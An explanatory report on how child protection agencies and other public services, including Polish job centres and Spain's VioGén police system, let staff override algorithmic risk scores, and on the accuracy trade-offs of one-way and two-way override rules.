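# Override rules for risk scores in child protection and similar public services

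## Risk scores, frontline decisions and why overrides exist

Many child protection agencies compute a risk score for families reported for suspected maltreatment. The score is a number, or a level such as "high", that ranks families by the likelihood of a later event, usually new contact with the agency or the removal of a child. Probation departments, police forces and employment services use comparable scores. A worker or supervisor usually makes the final decision and may override the score. An override is a recorded decision to replace the scoring tool's risk level, or the action it recommends, with another. Agencies write rules on who may override, in which direction and for what reasons.

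Statistical formulas have usually predicted at least as well as professionals working without them, which gives agencies a reason to limit overrides. Agencies also have a reason to allow overrides, because a worker may know a decisive fact that the formula did not include. How much each reason matters depends on what the tool predicts, how often it is wrong and when in a case workers receive the score.

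### From the hotline call to an open case

A teacher might phone a child abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry and talks of nights alone at home. The response depends on the agency's tools.

About two thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of assessment forms from the nonprofit Evident Change. Evident Change's *Using the SDM Model at Each Decision Point* (2022) matches each form to one decision. The hotline worker completes an intake assessment to decide whether to screen a report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). Los Angeles County DCFS's *Submission and Approval of Structured Decision Making (SDM) Tools* (2022) requires the worker to finish this form by the end of the shift and a supervisor to approve it within one calendar day of submission. If the report is screened in, an investigator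 visits the family and completes a safety assessment to help decide whether the child can stay at home now.

In California, the investigator fills in the SDM risk assessment after completing the safety assessment and reaching a conclusion on the teacher's allegation, and no later than 30 days after first meeting the family. The tool then computes a scored risk level of low, moderate, high or very high. Staff can override this level, and the level on file after any override is the final risk level. Together with the safety decision, the final level determines the default recommendation, which is the action the system selects unless someone changes it. If the child is safe at home, the default is to close the matter at low or moderate risk, and to refer the family to services or open a case at high or very high risk. The worker records what the agency actually did and explains any difference.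 Staff at an SDM agency can therefore depart from the tool on either the risk level or the recommended action, so a count of changed risk levels alone will miss some departures.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since 2016 to score calls during screening, before anyone has visited the home. According to a 2024 research summary by the county's Department of Human Services, the call screener gathers details from the caller, adds other members of the household, checks the names against the county's data warehouse and then generates a score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest and lowest scores, the software preselects a decision to screen in or out, which a supervisor may override. Once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The investigator therefore decides whether to open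 a case without the risk information that California investigators have on screen when they make that decision.

### The form and the model

The SDM risk assessment is an actuarial tool. It adds up weighted items that researchers chose for their statistical link to a later outcome. Some items are matters of record, such as earlier reports or a child's age, while others require the worker to judge the caregivers' circumstances using written definitions. The form gives one level for neglect and one for abuse, and the higher of the two becomes the scored risk level.

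Coulthard, Mallett and Taylor (2020), in *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"*, distinguish actuarial tools from consensus tools, whose items experts choose by agreement, without testing them statistically against outcomes. Consensus tools may also have scores, and workers may be unable to tell the two types apart. Anyone setting an override rule needs to know which type the agency has, because the statistical argument for restricting overrides applies only to a tool that someone has checked against outcomes. Coulthard and colleagues also note that actuarial forms tend to be short, since few links between family characteristics and outcomes are strong enough to hold across populations. A short form will leave out much that matters in a particular family.

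The AFST is a predictive risk model, which computes a score from administrative records without the worker filling in any items. Its developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 pieces of information that the county already held when each referral came in. Such a model can draw on far more history than a screener could read during a call, but those records don't include the details of the teacher's account.

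The difference affects what an override means, because an investigator who disagrees with an SDM level can reconsider a judgment item and change the total without recording an override. An AFST screener has no items to reconsider, so disagreement has to appear in the decision itself.

The Allegheny department, which has a stake in the question, argues that manual forms leave out relevant factors, contain subjective items and are easy to fill in incorrectly. It cites a California study by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped to build the AFST, and colleagues. They compared the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model ranked as highest risk with an equally large group whom the SDM form placed at very high risk. The share later placed in foster care was 74.9 percent in the model's group and 50.3 percent in the SDM group. The model's group also had more repeat referrals and more allegations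 that investigators upheld. If that advantage holds elsewhere, workers using a model will have fewer errors to correct than workers using a form, and a larger share of their overrides will have to draw on information outside the records to be right.

### What the scores predict

Both tools predict a family's later involvement with the child protection system, rather than maltreatment itself. The SDM risk assessment estimates how likely a family is to have further involvement with child protective services, generally over the next 12 to 24 months. The AFST estimates how likely a judge is to order the child removed from home within two years of the report. Its first version also predicted repeat referrals, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

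Agencies predict further involvement with child protection and removal from the home because they have records of both. Maltreatment that nobody reports does not appear in the data, and a mistaken report counts as further involvement. Removal is more serious, but it depends on what caseworkers recommend and judges decide as well as what parents do.

Official descriptions do not always make this distinction. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Bench Card* on SDM tells judges that the risk assessment estimates the probability that a child in the household "will be maltreated in the next two years", whereas Evident Change describes it as estimating the likelihood of "future involvement". The bench card usefully cautions that the level is a valid estimate of probability and not a prediction. A "high" level means that the family belongs to a group in which a larger share of families later had the outcome,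 but it does not identify which families will have it.

A worker who raises a risk level because a child could suffer a rare but severe injury may thus be assessing a different risk from the one the tool was built to predict. The family may be unlikely to return to the agency's attention, as the tool indicates, and the worker may still be right to worry. An evaluator who checks the override against agency records will count it as a mistake if no new report arrives.

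### How accurate is a score?

Three measures recur in studies of these tools. The ten families below are invented.

| Family | Score | Child removed within two years |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 19 | Yes |
| B | 17 | No |
| C | 16 | Yes |
| D | 14 | No |
| E | 12 | No |
| F | 10 | No |
| G | 9 | Yes |
| H | 6 | No |
| I | 4 | No |
| J | 2 | No |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Three families here had a child removed and seven did not, which makes 21 pairs of one family with a removal and one without. Family A ranks above all seven families without a removal, family C above six and family G above three. The score therefore orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.76.

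Sensitivity and precision depend on a cutoff. Suppose the agency screens in every family with a score of 14 or more. Sensitivity is the share of families with the outcome that are screened in, here two of three, or 67 percent. Precision is the share of screened-in families that go on to have the outcome, here two of four, or 50 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 9 catches all three removals but reduces precision to three in seven, or 43 percent. The AUC stays at 0.76 because the ranking has not changed.

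Precision also depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so a tool with a respectable AUC can still be wrong about most of the families it flags. If only three of 100 families will have a removal, a tool with the same error rates as in the table at the cutoff of 14 would still flag two of the three, but it would also flag about 28 families without a removal, and precision would drop to about 7 percent.

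With the cutoff at 14, a supervisor who screens out family B raises precision to 67 percent and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Screening out family C instead cuts both to 33 percent. Screening in family H leaves sensitivity at 67 percent and lowers precision to 40 percent. Because an upward override can never reduce sensitivity, an agency that looks only at missed cases will see no harm in upward overrides, even when most are mistaken.

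Real tools in this field do somewhat worse than the invented one. *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 67 results on risk assessment instruments and found an average AUC of 0.681. This means that if we compare a family that had the outcome with one that didn't, the family that didn't ranks higher nearly a third of the time. Workers could therefore correct many errors, if they can tell which scores are wrong.

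### Why departures should lose accuracy on average

The case for following the score goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared combining information about a person by an explicit rule, such as an equation or table, with combining it informally, in a clinician's head. He reviewed about 20 studies (counts differ, and Coulthard and colleagues give sixteen). In all but one, the explicit rule did about as well as the clinician or better. In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

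Coulthard and colleagues summarise the psychologist Robyn Dawes's possible explanations for this pattern. He argued that fatigue, recent experiences and the order in which facts arrive all sway people's judgments, and that a professional's own cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. A formula always gives the same fact the same weight.

The older evidence comparing risk assessment tools with professional judgment is weaker than its reputation, at least for predictions of offending, where researchers have examined it most closely. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict … Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, re-examined 46 studies behind the earlier reviews and rated 41 as having a high risk of bias. Only 12 compared judgment with a tool in the same sample. In 19, the researchers had inferred the professional's judgment from a legal decision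 such as release, which may reflect crowding or the law as much as anyone's estimate of risk.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments …* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgment, covering 45,673 judgments. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately, and the result held after the researchers accounted for risk of bias. Feedback may account for part of the difference, since professionals seldom learn after each case whether they were right. The 2021 review by Viljoen and colleagues describes an experiment in which laypeople who got such feedback matched a commercial tool, and a later one in which people without it did worse than the tools.

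Child protection has less direct evidence. Van der Put and colleagues found that actuarial instruments outperformed clinical ones, but clinical instruments already give workers some structure, so this is not a comparison with unaided judgment. In some pooled analyses, actuarial tools do not outperform structured clinical ones. It is reasonable to expect the general pattern to hold in child protection, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

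### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding an equation. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation, because a broken leg is too rare for it to include but means the professor almost certainly won't go.

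The child protection equivalent might be a father whose violence accounts for most of a family's score and who began a long prison sentence last week, or a mother's new partner whose history of abuse in another state is missing from the county's records. In both examples, the worker can verify the fact, it bears strongly on the outcome, and the score does not already reflect it. An impression that a mother "seems cooperative" is a much weaker reason to override the score. So is a long history of reports, because the tool has usually counted them already and an override would count them twice.

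Meehl's two arguments are compatible. The comparison studies test a tool used alone against a person judging alone, across every case. Under an override rule, workers change the tool's output only in the cases they choose. A worker who would be less accurate than the tool over a whole caseload could still improve on it by overriding only for true broken legs. Overrides reduce errors only if they correct more than they introduce. If 100 overrides correct 40 of the tool's errors and introduce 60 new ones, the agency makes 20 more errors than if it had followed the tool. The result depends on whether workers can tell a broken leg from an ordinary hunch, which studies of unaided judgment do not measure.

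Workers explain their disagreements in broken-leg terms. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When their decisions diverged from the score, caseworkers pointed to the algorithm's heavy reliance on past events and its lack of context. They paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. The transcripts showed no sign that caseworkers opposed algorithms on principle. Such an explanation may be correct, but workers could give it for almost any family, since every family has some context that a score leaves out.

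### Two opposite errors

Researchers have named two errors people make with these tools. Automation bias means following a tool's output when other available information shows it is wrong, as when the screener learns of the father's imprisonment and still accepts the high score. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, as when an investigator keeps lowering scored risk levels because an interview went well, and those families keep coming back to the agency.

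Neither error is visible in a single decision. A screener may agree with the score after checking it carefully or without checking it at all, and may override it because of a decisive fact or a dislike of the tool. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since the tool may be excellent or staff may have stopped looking for mistakes. Rules that make overrides harder, such as requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval, should reduce algorithm aversion. But they also add work for screeners who have found a decisive fact the score missed, and some will let the score stand.

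## What an override rule has to specify

An override rule has to specify which way staff may move a risk level, how far, on what grounds and with whose approval. California's rule for the SDM risk assessment covers all four in a few paragraphs. Agencies elsewhere use close variants of it.

California has two kinds of override. The agency requires a policy override whenever any of four listed conditions is present, and this moves the family straight to "very high", whatever its score. A worker can make a discretionary override if they judge that the scored risk level is too low. This raises the level by one step, from low to moderate for instance, and the worker has to write down the reasons. Both kinds need a supervisor's approval. The final risk level is the highest of the scored level and the levels set by the two overrides, so an override can never put a family below its scored level.

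### Direction

A one-way rule lets workers raise the risk level but not lower it. South Australia has such a rule, according to the *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) from NCCD, which later became Evident Change. Arkansas has one too, under Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessments Procedure Manual* (2026). In North Carolina, workers may move the first assessment one level up or down, under Evident Change's *SDM Risk Assessment Policy & Procedures Manual* (2025). These agencies all use SDM forms, so the direction of the rule is a policy choice rather than a technical limit of the tool.

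| Agency | Discretionary override at first assessment | Listed conditions raise the level to | Supervisor must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Up one level | Very high | Both kinds |
| Arkansas | Up one level | Very high | Discretionary overrides |
| South Australia | Up one level | High (the top level) | Both kinds |
| North Carolina | Up or down one level | High (the top level) | Both kinds, in writing |

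Evident Change gives Arkansas workers three reasons for the ban on lowering. Investigators complete the assessment very soon after meeting a family. They add points only when they have enough information to support them, and otherwise answer "no", so a score is more likely to be too low than too high. If it is too low, the family may get little or no help, and the agency often has no chance to correct the mistake.

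Only the third reason clearly favours raising the level over lowering it, and it concerns how much harm a mistake does, not how often workers make one. A worker who has known a family only briefly judges less reliably in both directions, so that reason alone would also count against raising the level. The point about missing answers depends on how researchers built the tool. If the investigators whose records they used also answered "no" when unsure, the share of families who returned at each level already reflects those gaps, and the typical score is not too low.

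California drops the restriction later in a case. At the reassessment, which helps staff decide whether to keep a case open, a worker may move the risk level one step up or down with a supervisor's approval. The state explains that after at least six months the worker knows the family well. The Arkansas reassessment form from Evident Change (2025) has the same option.

The explanation fits some cases better than others. California requires a reassessment at least every six months, and sooner if circumstances change, so some workers will have known the family for less than six months when they complete one. Others will have taken over the case from a colleague. If knowledge of the family justifies lowering the level, an agency could write a minimum period of contact into the rule.

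### Size of the change

Restricting a discretionary override to one step limits the harm from a single poor judgment, but it also means that many overrides change very little. In California, when the child is safe at home, low and moderate risk share one default recommendation, and high and very high risk share another, so only an increase from moderate to high changes the recommendation. The other two one-step increases mainly affect how often a worker should visit if the agency opens a case.

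A discretionary override cannot produce a recommendation to open a case for a low-scoring family, even if the investigator is convinced the family needs one. The override only raises the family to moderate risk, where the default recommendation is still to close.

South Australia has three risk levels and recommends keeping a case open only at "high." For open cases, NCCD recommends one face-to-face meeting a month with the caregiver and child at low risk, two at moderate and three at high. Moving a family from moderate to high therefore changes the recommendation from closing the case to keeping it open with three meetings a month.

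A one-step rule also applies equally to families close to the next level and families far from it. In North Carolina, 5 to 11 points on the neglect scale count as high risk. A downward override moves a family with 5 points to moderate, though it was only one point above that level, and does the same for a family with 11, which was seven points above. An agency that allows downward overrides could limit them to families near the boundary, where a smaller error in the score would justify the change.

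### Listed conditions

Arkansas has four conditions for a policy override:

- an injury from abuse or neglect to a child younger than three;
- sexual abuse where the perpetrator is likely to have access to the child;
- a serious non-accidental injury that requires medical treatment;
- the death of a child, now or in the past, through a caregiver's abuse or neglect.

Evident Change explains that the situations that call for a policy override are so serious that the agency should work intensively with the family even if the family is unlikely to come back. A policy override therefore doesn't imply that the tool misjudged the likelihood of further involvement, and it isn't a mistake if the family never returns. In Arkansas, at least, a discretionary override does mean that the worker thinks further involvement is more likely than the score suggests. Anyone checking overrides against later outcomes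 has to separate the two types, which is impossible if the agency stores only the final risk level.

Small differences in wording change which families a condition covers. North Carolina's condition on injuries to young children includes three-year-olds and vulnerable children of any age, while the Arkansas and South Australia versions cover only children under three. South Australia applies its sexual abuse condition if the perpetrator "may" have access to the child, a lower standard than "likely". Arkansas counts sprains, bruises and welts as serious injuries if they needed medical treatment.

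The rule should also specify when a condition stops applying. In Arkansas, a child's death raises the household to very high risk at every new risk assessment, however long ago it happened. In North Carolina, three of the four conditions lapse once the person responsible has completed treatment, but serious injury does not. Reassessments in California and Arkansas count only events in the period under review, so an injury that opened a case does not by itself keep the family at very high risk until the case closes.

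Arkansas applies no override to a family that already scores very high. A count of policy overrides will therefore miss some families in which a child died or suffered a serious injury. To learn how common these conditions are, the agency needs to record them for every family.

### The written reason and the approver

California asks for a written description of why the level should be higher, and suggests that the worker may know of conditions affecting risk that the items do not capture. Arkansas is stricter, requiring specific, factual reasons that do not repeat anything the worker has already scored. Evident Change warns against "doubling down", which means raising the level because an item seems to deserve more weight than the tool gives it. For example, a worker who has scored a mother's drug use may not cite it as grounds for an override. If the worker still wants to do so, Evident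 Change suggests rechecking the safety assessment, in case the drug use poses an immediate danger that the worker failed to mark there.

Arkansas also bars discretionary overrides made only to keep providing services. This rules out an understandable misuse, since a worker may believe that a family would benefit from help without believing that it is at higher risk.

A worker might meet the Arkansas standard by explaining that a violent former partner leaves prison next week and plans to move back in, since the form has no item for someone about to join the household. If the missing fact is an earlier investigation in another state, the worker should correct the item instead, because the form already counts history from elsewhere.

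Evident Change tells North Carolina workers to use discretionary overrides only in exceptional cases and to document their support for each one. Without a description of what counts as exceptional, a supervisor has little basis for judging whether a worker has followed the rule. The Arkansas test is easier to apply because a supervisor can compare the stated reason with the list of items.

According to Evident Change, approval is meant to confirm that at least one other person finds the worker's reasoning sound. A supervisor who has heard only the worker's account can judge whether the reason is coherent, but not whether it is true. So for a reason such as the prison release, the rule could require the worker to attach the source.

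### Changing the level or changing the action

California's one-way rule applies only to the risk level, so staff may still depart from the recommended action in either direction if they explain why. They may open a case for a low-risk family if a threat to the child's safety remains unresolved. They may decline to open one for a high-risk family that has refused voluntary services if the agency does not intend to go to court. They may also decline if community services are already dealing with the family's main needs, but the worker must be certain that the family has an appointment and then verify that the family followed through.

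South Australia bars workers from lowering the risk level but lets them close a high-risk case under three conditions. There must be no unresolved threat to safety, the risk level must be based entirely on past events, and the caregivers must have none of the current problems listed on the form, such as drug use or family violence. The worker has to document the rationale, and a manager has to approve the decision. NCCD asks only for a supervisor's approval when a worker raises the risk level, so closing a case, which could leave a child without help, needs more senior approval.

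In effect, this is a downward override for one kind of reason the agency defined in advance. Because it doesn't change the scored risk level, evaluators can compare high-risk families whose cases the agency closed with those whose cases it kept open. The drawback for families is that their files still list them as high risk.

An agency should decide explicitly whether its rule restricts lowering the risk level or doing less than the level calls for. A ban on lowering the level does little to prevent missed cases if staff can still close high-risk cases with a one-line explanation. The ban may also burden families less than it first appears to if staff can do less when they have a good reason.

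### Who sees the score

In Arkansas, the investigator computes the risk level, and Evident Change instructs workers to tell the family once it is final so that parents can make an informed choice about their future. A parent who knows the level and how the worker reached it can also point out a wrong answer.

Los Angeles County shows its scores to supervisors. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive risk model that scores every report the hotline sends for investigation. An investigation gets closer supervision if the score is in the top tenth and the report involves a child aged 10 or younger. Caseworkers have no access to the software that identifies these investigations.

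An evaluation found that the rate of deaths and near-deaths after these investigations was 23 percent lower than after equally high-scoring investigations outside the pilot offices. Other differences between the offices may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that a score can be useful without setting a default for the caseworker to accept or override.

Since July 2025, three Los Angeles offices have also used low scores to select reports for reconsideration after the hotline has screened them in. A report qualifies for review if its score is in the bottom half, the hotline judged that a response could wait five days, and no listed exclusion applies. The exclusions include a current allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and an adult with an earlier substantiated finding. Staff read the hotline worker's narrative and check other records. Participants in a review meeting then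 decide by consensus whether to investigate, and a senior manager approves any closure.

The list works in the opposite way to the SDM policy overrides, because each condition stops staff from doing less. It also excludes most low-scoring reports. In the first five months, 58 percent of the 2,005 investigations in the three offices had scores in the bottom half, but only 19 percent met the initial criteria. Even with these exclusions, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues found that all three offices had received flagged neglect reports whose narratives showed a need to investigate. Typically the family had little history with the agency, so the model had little information to score. The county planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, partly to see whether families came back after a closure. So far, the review shows that staff will use a low score to reconsider a case, but it does not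 show whether they do so safely.

New York City restricts access further. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) describes a model that the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) runs on the tenth day of an investigation to estimate the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the following 24 months. ACS has about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality-assurance review, so it reviews those that rank highest. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the city reports that ACS uses the model only to choose cases for review.

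The review itself can affect a family. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist may direct investigators to take steps they would otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, referring the family to services or consulting the agency's family court lawyers. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the algorithm flagged a case.

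Hiding the score from reviewers prevents them from deferring to it, but they still know that their cases ranked near the top, which could influence them in much the same way. Secrecy also prevents the people best placed to notice a mistake from objecting to it. For example, an investigator may know that the history recorded for a family belongs to someone else with the same name, but cannot object to a flag that nobody has mentioned.

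Such mistakes matter because most flags are wrong. In an internal audit obtained by The Markup, ACS acknowledged that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", since severe harm is rare. ACS also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one year old. Low precision is easier to defend when a flag leads to extra review than when it opens a case by default. But ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes outcomes such as removal, and its spokesperson said that designing an experiment was not feasible. Even without an experiment, the agency could compare families who ranked just above the cutoff with those just below it.

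### What a one-way rule does to the figures

A hypothetical agency uses a risk tool to assess 1,000 families. The tool scores 300 families as high risk, and 120 of them "recur", meaning that they come back to the agency within two years. The other 700 score lower, and 105 of them recur. Workers want to raise the risk level of 50 lower-scoring families, of which 15 would recur, and lower the level of 50 high-scoring families, of which 10 would recur. The agency flags every family whose final level is high.

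| Rule | Families flagged | Flagged families that recur | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No overrides | 300 | 120 | 40% | 53% |
| One-way (raise only) | 350 | 135 | 38.6% | 60% |
| Two-way (raise and lower) | 300 | 125 | 41.7% | 56% |

These workers have useful knowledge. The families whose scores they want to raise have a recurrence rate of 30 percent, twice the average for the lower-scoring group. The families whose scores they want to lower have a rate of 20 percent, half the average for the high-scoring group. Precision still falls under the one-way rule, because the families added to the high-scoring group have a lower recurrence rate than the 40 percent among those already in it. A manager who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the workers had chosen badly.

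Sensitivity is misleading in the other direction, because an increase under a one-way rule is not evidence of good judgment. If the agency had raised 50 lower-scoring families at random, about 7 or 8 of them would have recurred, and sensitivity would have reached about 57 percent. That is slightly higher than the two-way rule achieves with skilled workers.

The two-way rule is easier to assess because it flags the same number of families as the tool alone. It finds five more recurrences among 300 families, a small but clear improvement.

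A fair test of the one-way rule compares it with another way to flag 350 families, such as lowering the cutoff to add the next 50 families by score. Of the 50 families that workers raised, 15 had a recurrence. If 12 of the next 50 by score had one, the overrides caught more recurrences. If 18 did, the agency would have caught more by lowering the cutoff and allowing no overrides.

Some details affect how an agency runs this test:

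- Families on both lists cancel out. If 20 of the workers' 50 are also among the next 50 by score, the comparison is between the remaining 30 on each list.
- Short forms produce many tied scores, so the agency may need to draw some of the next 50 at random from families with the same total.
- Policy overrides should be left out, since they do not depend on the likelihood of recurrence.
- Services may prevent some recurrences among the families that workers raised, which would make the overrides look worse than they were.

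### Is the asymmetry worth it?

In this example, the one-way rule catches 10 more recurrences than the two-way rule, but it also flags 40 more families that have no recurrence. An agency that prefers the one-way rule accepts four unneeded interventions for each additional recurrence it catches.

The argument for a one-way rule, which lets workers raise a risk level but not lower it, is that a child whose risk is missed may die. An agency can close an unnecessary case at the next reassessment, but it cannot reverse a death. The rule also protects against workload pressure, since a worker with too many cases has a motive to lower the level. The Los Angeles offices have faced a version of this problem. One of them gives caseworkers credit for time spent preparing a low-score review, and its supervisors screen the referrals first so that the credit does not encourage them to close cases without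 proper vetting.

Very few recurrences are deaths, which weakens the argument. Many are new reports that are never substantiated, so an agency cannot treat each one as being as harmful as a death. Policy overrides already cover the most serious situations without relying on a worker's forecast, so a discretionary one-way rule has to be justified mostly by its effect on ordinary recurrences. If an agency considers even those harmful enough to accept four unneeded interventions for each one, it could lower the cutoff for everyone, which would treat families with the same score alike.

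The case against one-way rules starts with the effect of intervention on families. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, told The Markup that she threw up from anxiety when ACS first came to her door in 2021. ACS investigated her again a year later. She said ACS determined that both reports were unfounded, and she blames one on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a disgruntled business partner.

Suppose a mother in Arkansas had the same history, and both reports alleged neglect. The Arkansas form counts earlier investigations whatever their findings, so these two add two points to her neglect score. If she is now homeless with a baby under two and someone reports her for neglect again, she gets four more points. With six points, she is classed as high risk, and the default is to refer her to prevention services. Without the two earlier investigations, she would have four points and be classed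 as moderate risk, and the default would be not to open a case, as long as the baby is safe.

A worker who has good evidence that both reports were malicious cannot lower the risk level. The worker can depart from the recommended action and explain why, but the level in the file will still be "high". If the ex-boyfriend calls the hotline again, the tool's prediction of further involvement will be correct, although the baby was never in danger.

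Unneeded intervention also uses staff time. Evident Change advises Arkansas not to refer low- and moderate-risk families for ongoing services when their children are safe, because the agency needs its resources for families at higher risk or in active danger. When a worker raises a family's risk level by mistake, that family competes with those families for the same visits.

A mistaken upward override can affect a family beyond the current case. The Arkansas form adds a point to both the neglect and abuse scales if a household has previously received ongoing child protective services. If the override leads to such services, the family will start its next assessment with a higher score, and the one-way rule will again prevent the worker from lowering the level.

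## Services where overrides are allowed but rare, and what the law requires

Poland's job centres and Spain's police both let staff change a computed level, but in the available figures staff kept it at least 95 percent of the time. European law treats the power to depart from a score as a protection for the person scored. It is unclear how much this protects people if staff seldom use it.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

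From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the first profile, for people likely to find work quickly, held 2 to 5 percent. About two thirds were in the second, which received the most resources. Around 30 percent were in the third, and they had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered them little.

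The tool used 24 items. The job centre already had eight of them on file, including age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, matching each answer to a fixed list of options that the labour ministry advised counsellors not to reveal. Unemployed people had no right of appeal against the result. A counsellor could change the result but had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

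Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

Lack of time and fear of repercussions explain much of the reluctance to override. The justification took time to write, and the ministry could inspect it later. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, so a careful justification could easily have taken as long as the interview.

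Belief in the tool probably explains less of why staff rarely override it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment. But in the government's evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and who were inclined to work around it without openly correcting it.

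The form had 22 options for what made it hard to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, so counsellors used workarounds. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. If counsellors did this by adjusting the answers, as SDM investigators can, the database would show a computed profile and no override.

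The ministry's manual gave counsellors poor guidance on when a change was justified. It allowed a change if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers, but formulas are usually more accurate than impressions of this kind. Homelessness was a much better reason, because counsellors could check it and the form had no way to record it.

Staff also departed from the recommended help without changing the profile. In exceptional cases, the law let them give people in the first profile services meant for the second. Some job centres used this exception to improve their performance figures, a practice one manager called "picking raisins", because people in the first profile were more likely to find work afterwards.

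Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, holding that parliament should have set out in law what data the system could use. The government then abolished the system.

### VioGén, the Spanish police system

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. They have carried out more than seven million assessments since 2007, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

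Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the form that police used from 2019. An officer marked 35 indicators as present or absent, and the system added up their weights to give one of five levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, as with California's first risk assessment. A 2014 study cited by Eticas found that officers kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases.

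That figure is old, and outsiders have had little chance to update it. As of 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Eticas had to work from public court records and interviews.

The one-way rule makes the 95 percent figure harder to interpret, because the figure includes any case in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it.

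Raising a risk level also created work, because police had to reassess low-risk cases every 60 days, medium-risk cases every 30, high-risk cases within seven days and extreme-risk cases within 72 hours. An officer who was unsure about a case and had a heavy workload therefore had a reason not to raise its level. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the computed level as their workload grew during the Covid-19 pandemic.

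An officer may have agreed that a woman belonged at a lower risk level than others and still thought she needed more protection than that level provided. The developers had set the cutoffs for an earlier version of the form partly so that the number of cases at each level would fit the resources available.

Spain has since replaced the system. Police began using a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect in mid-2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). In an earlier announcement, the ministry (2025) listed new indicators, recalibrated algorithms and links to more databases, including prison and court records. Police will also wait longer before routinely reassessing the highest-risk cases, so that a woman's risk level does not drop abruptly. The ministry's list of main changes does not mention the officer's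 power to raise a level.

The new protocol abolishes the "unappreciated" level, so every active case is now rated at least low risk. In Navarre, 791 of 1,956 active cases (40 percent) were at the abolished level in February 2025. Officers had raised levels in about one case in twenty, whereas the reform raised the label on every case at the lowest level. This does not necessarily mean more protection, because the protocol divides the low level in two according to whether court-ordered measures are in force.

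### Reading a low override rate

A low override rate may mean that staff agree with the scores or have stopped checking them. A lack of time could also explain the low rates in Poland and Spain, as could a fear of criticism in Poland.

If Polish counsellors could have spotted a mistake in 5 percent of profiles, changing 0.58 percent of profiles would have left almost nine in ten of those mistakes in place, even if every change was correct. If they could have spotted a mistake in only 0.6 percent of profiles, the same rate of changes would have been about right.

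Override rates also depend on whether an agency counts decisions or people. Eticas reports in one place that officers kept the risk level in 95 percent of cases, and in another that 95 percent of officers chose not to alter it. These two measures can differ widely. In Poland, counsellors left 99.4 percent of profiles unchanged, but only 50.7 percent of counsellors had never changed one.

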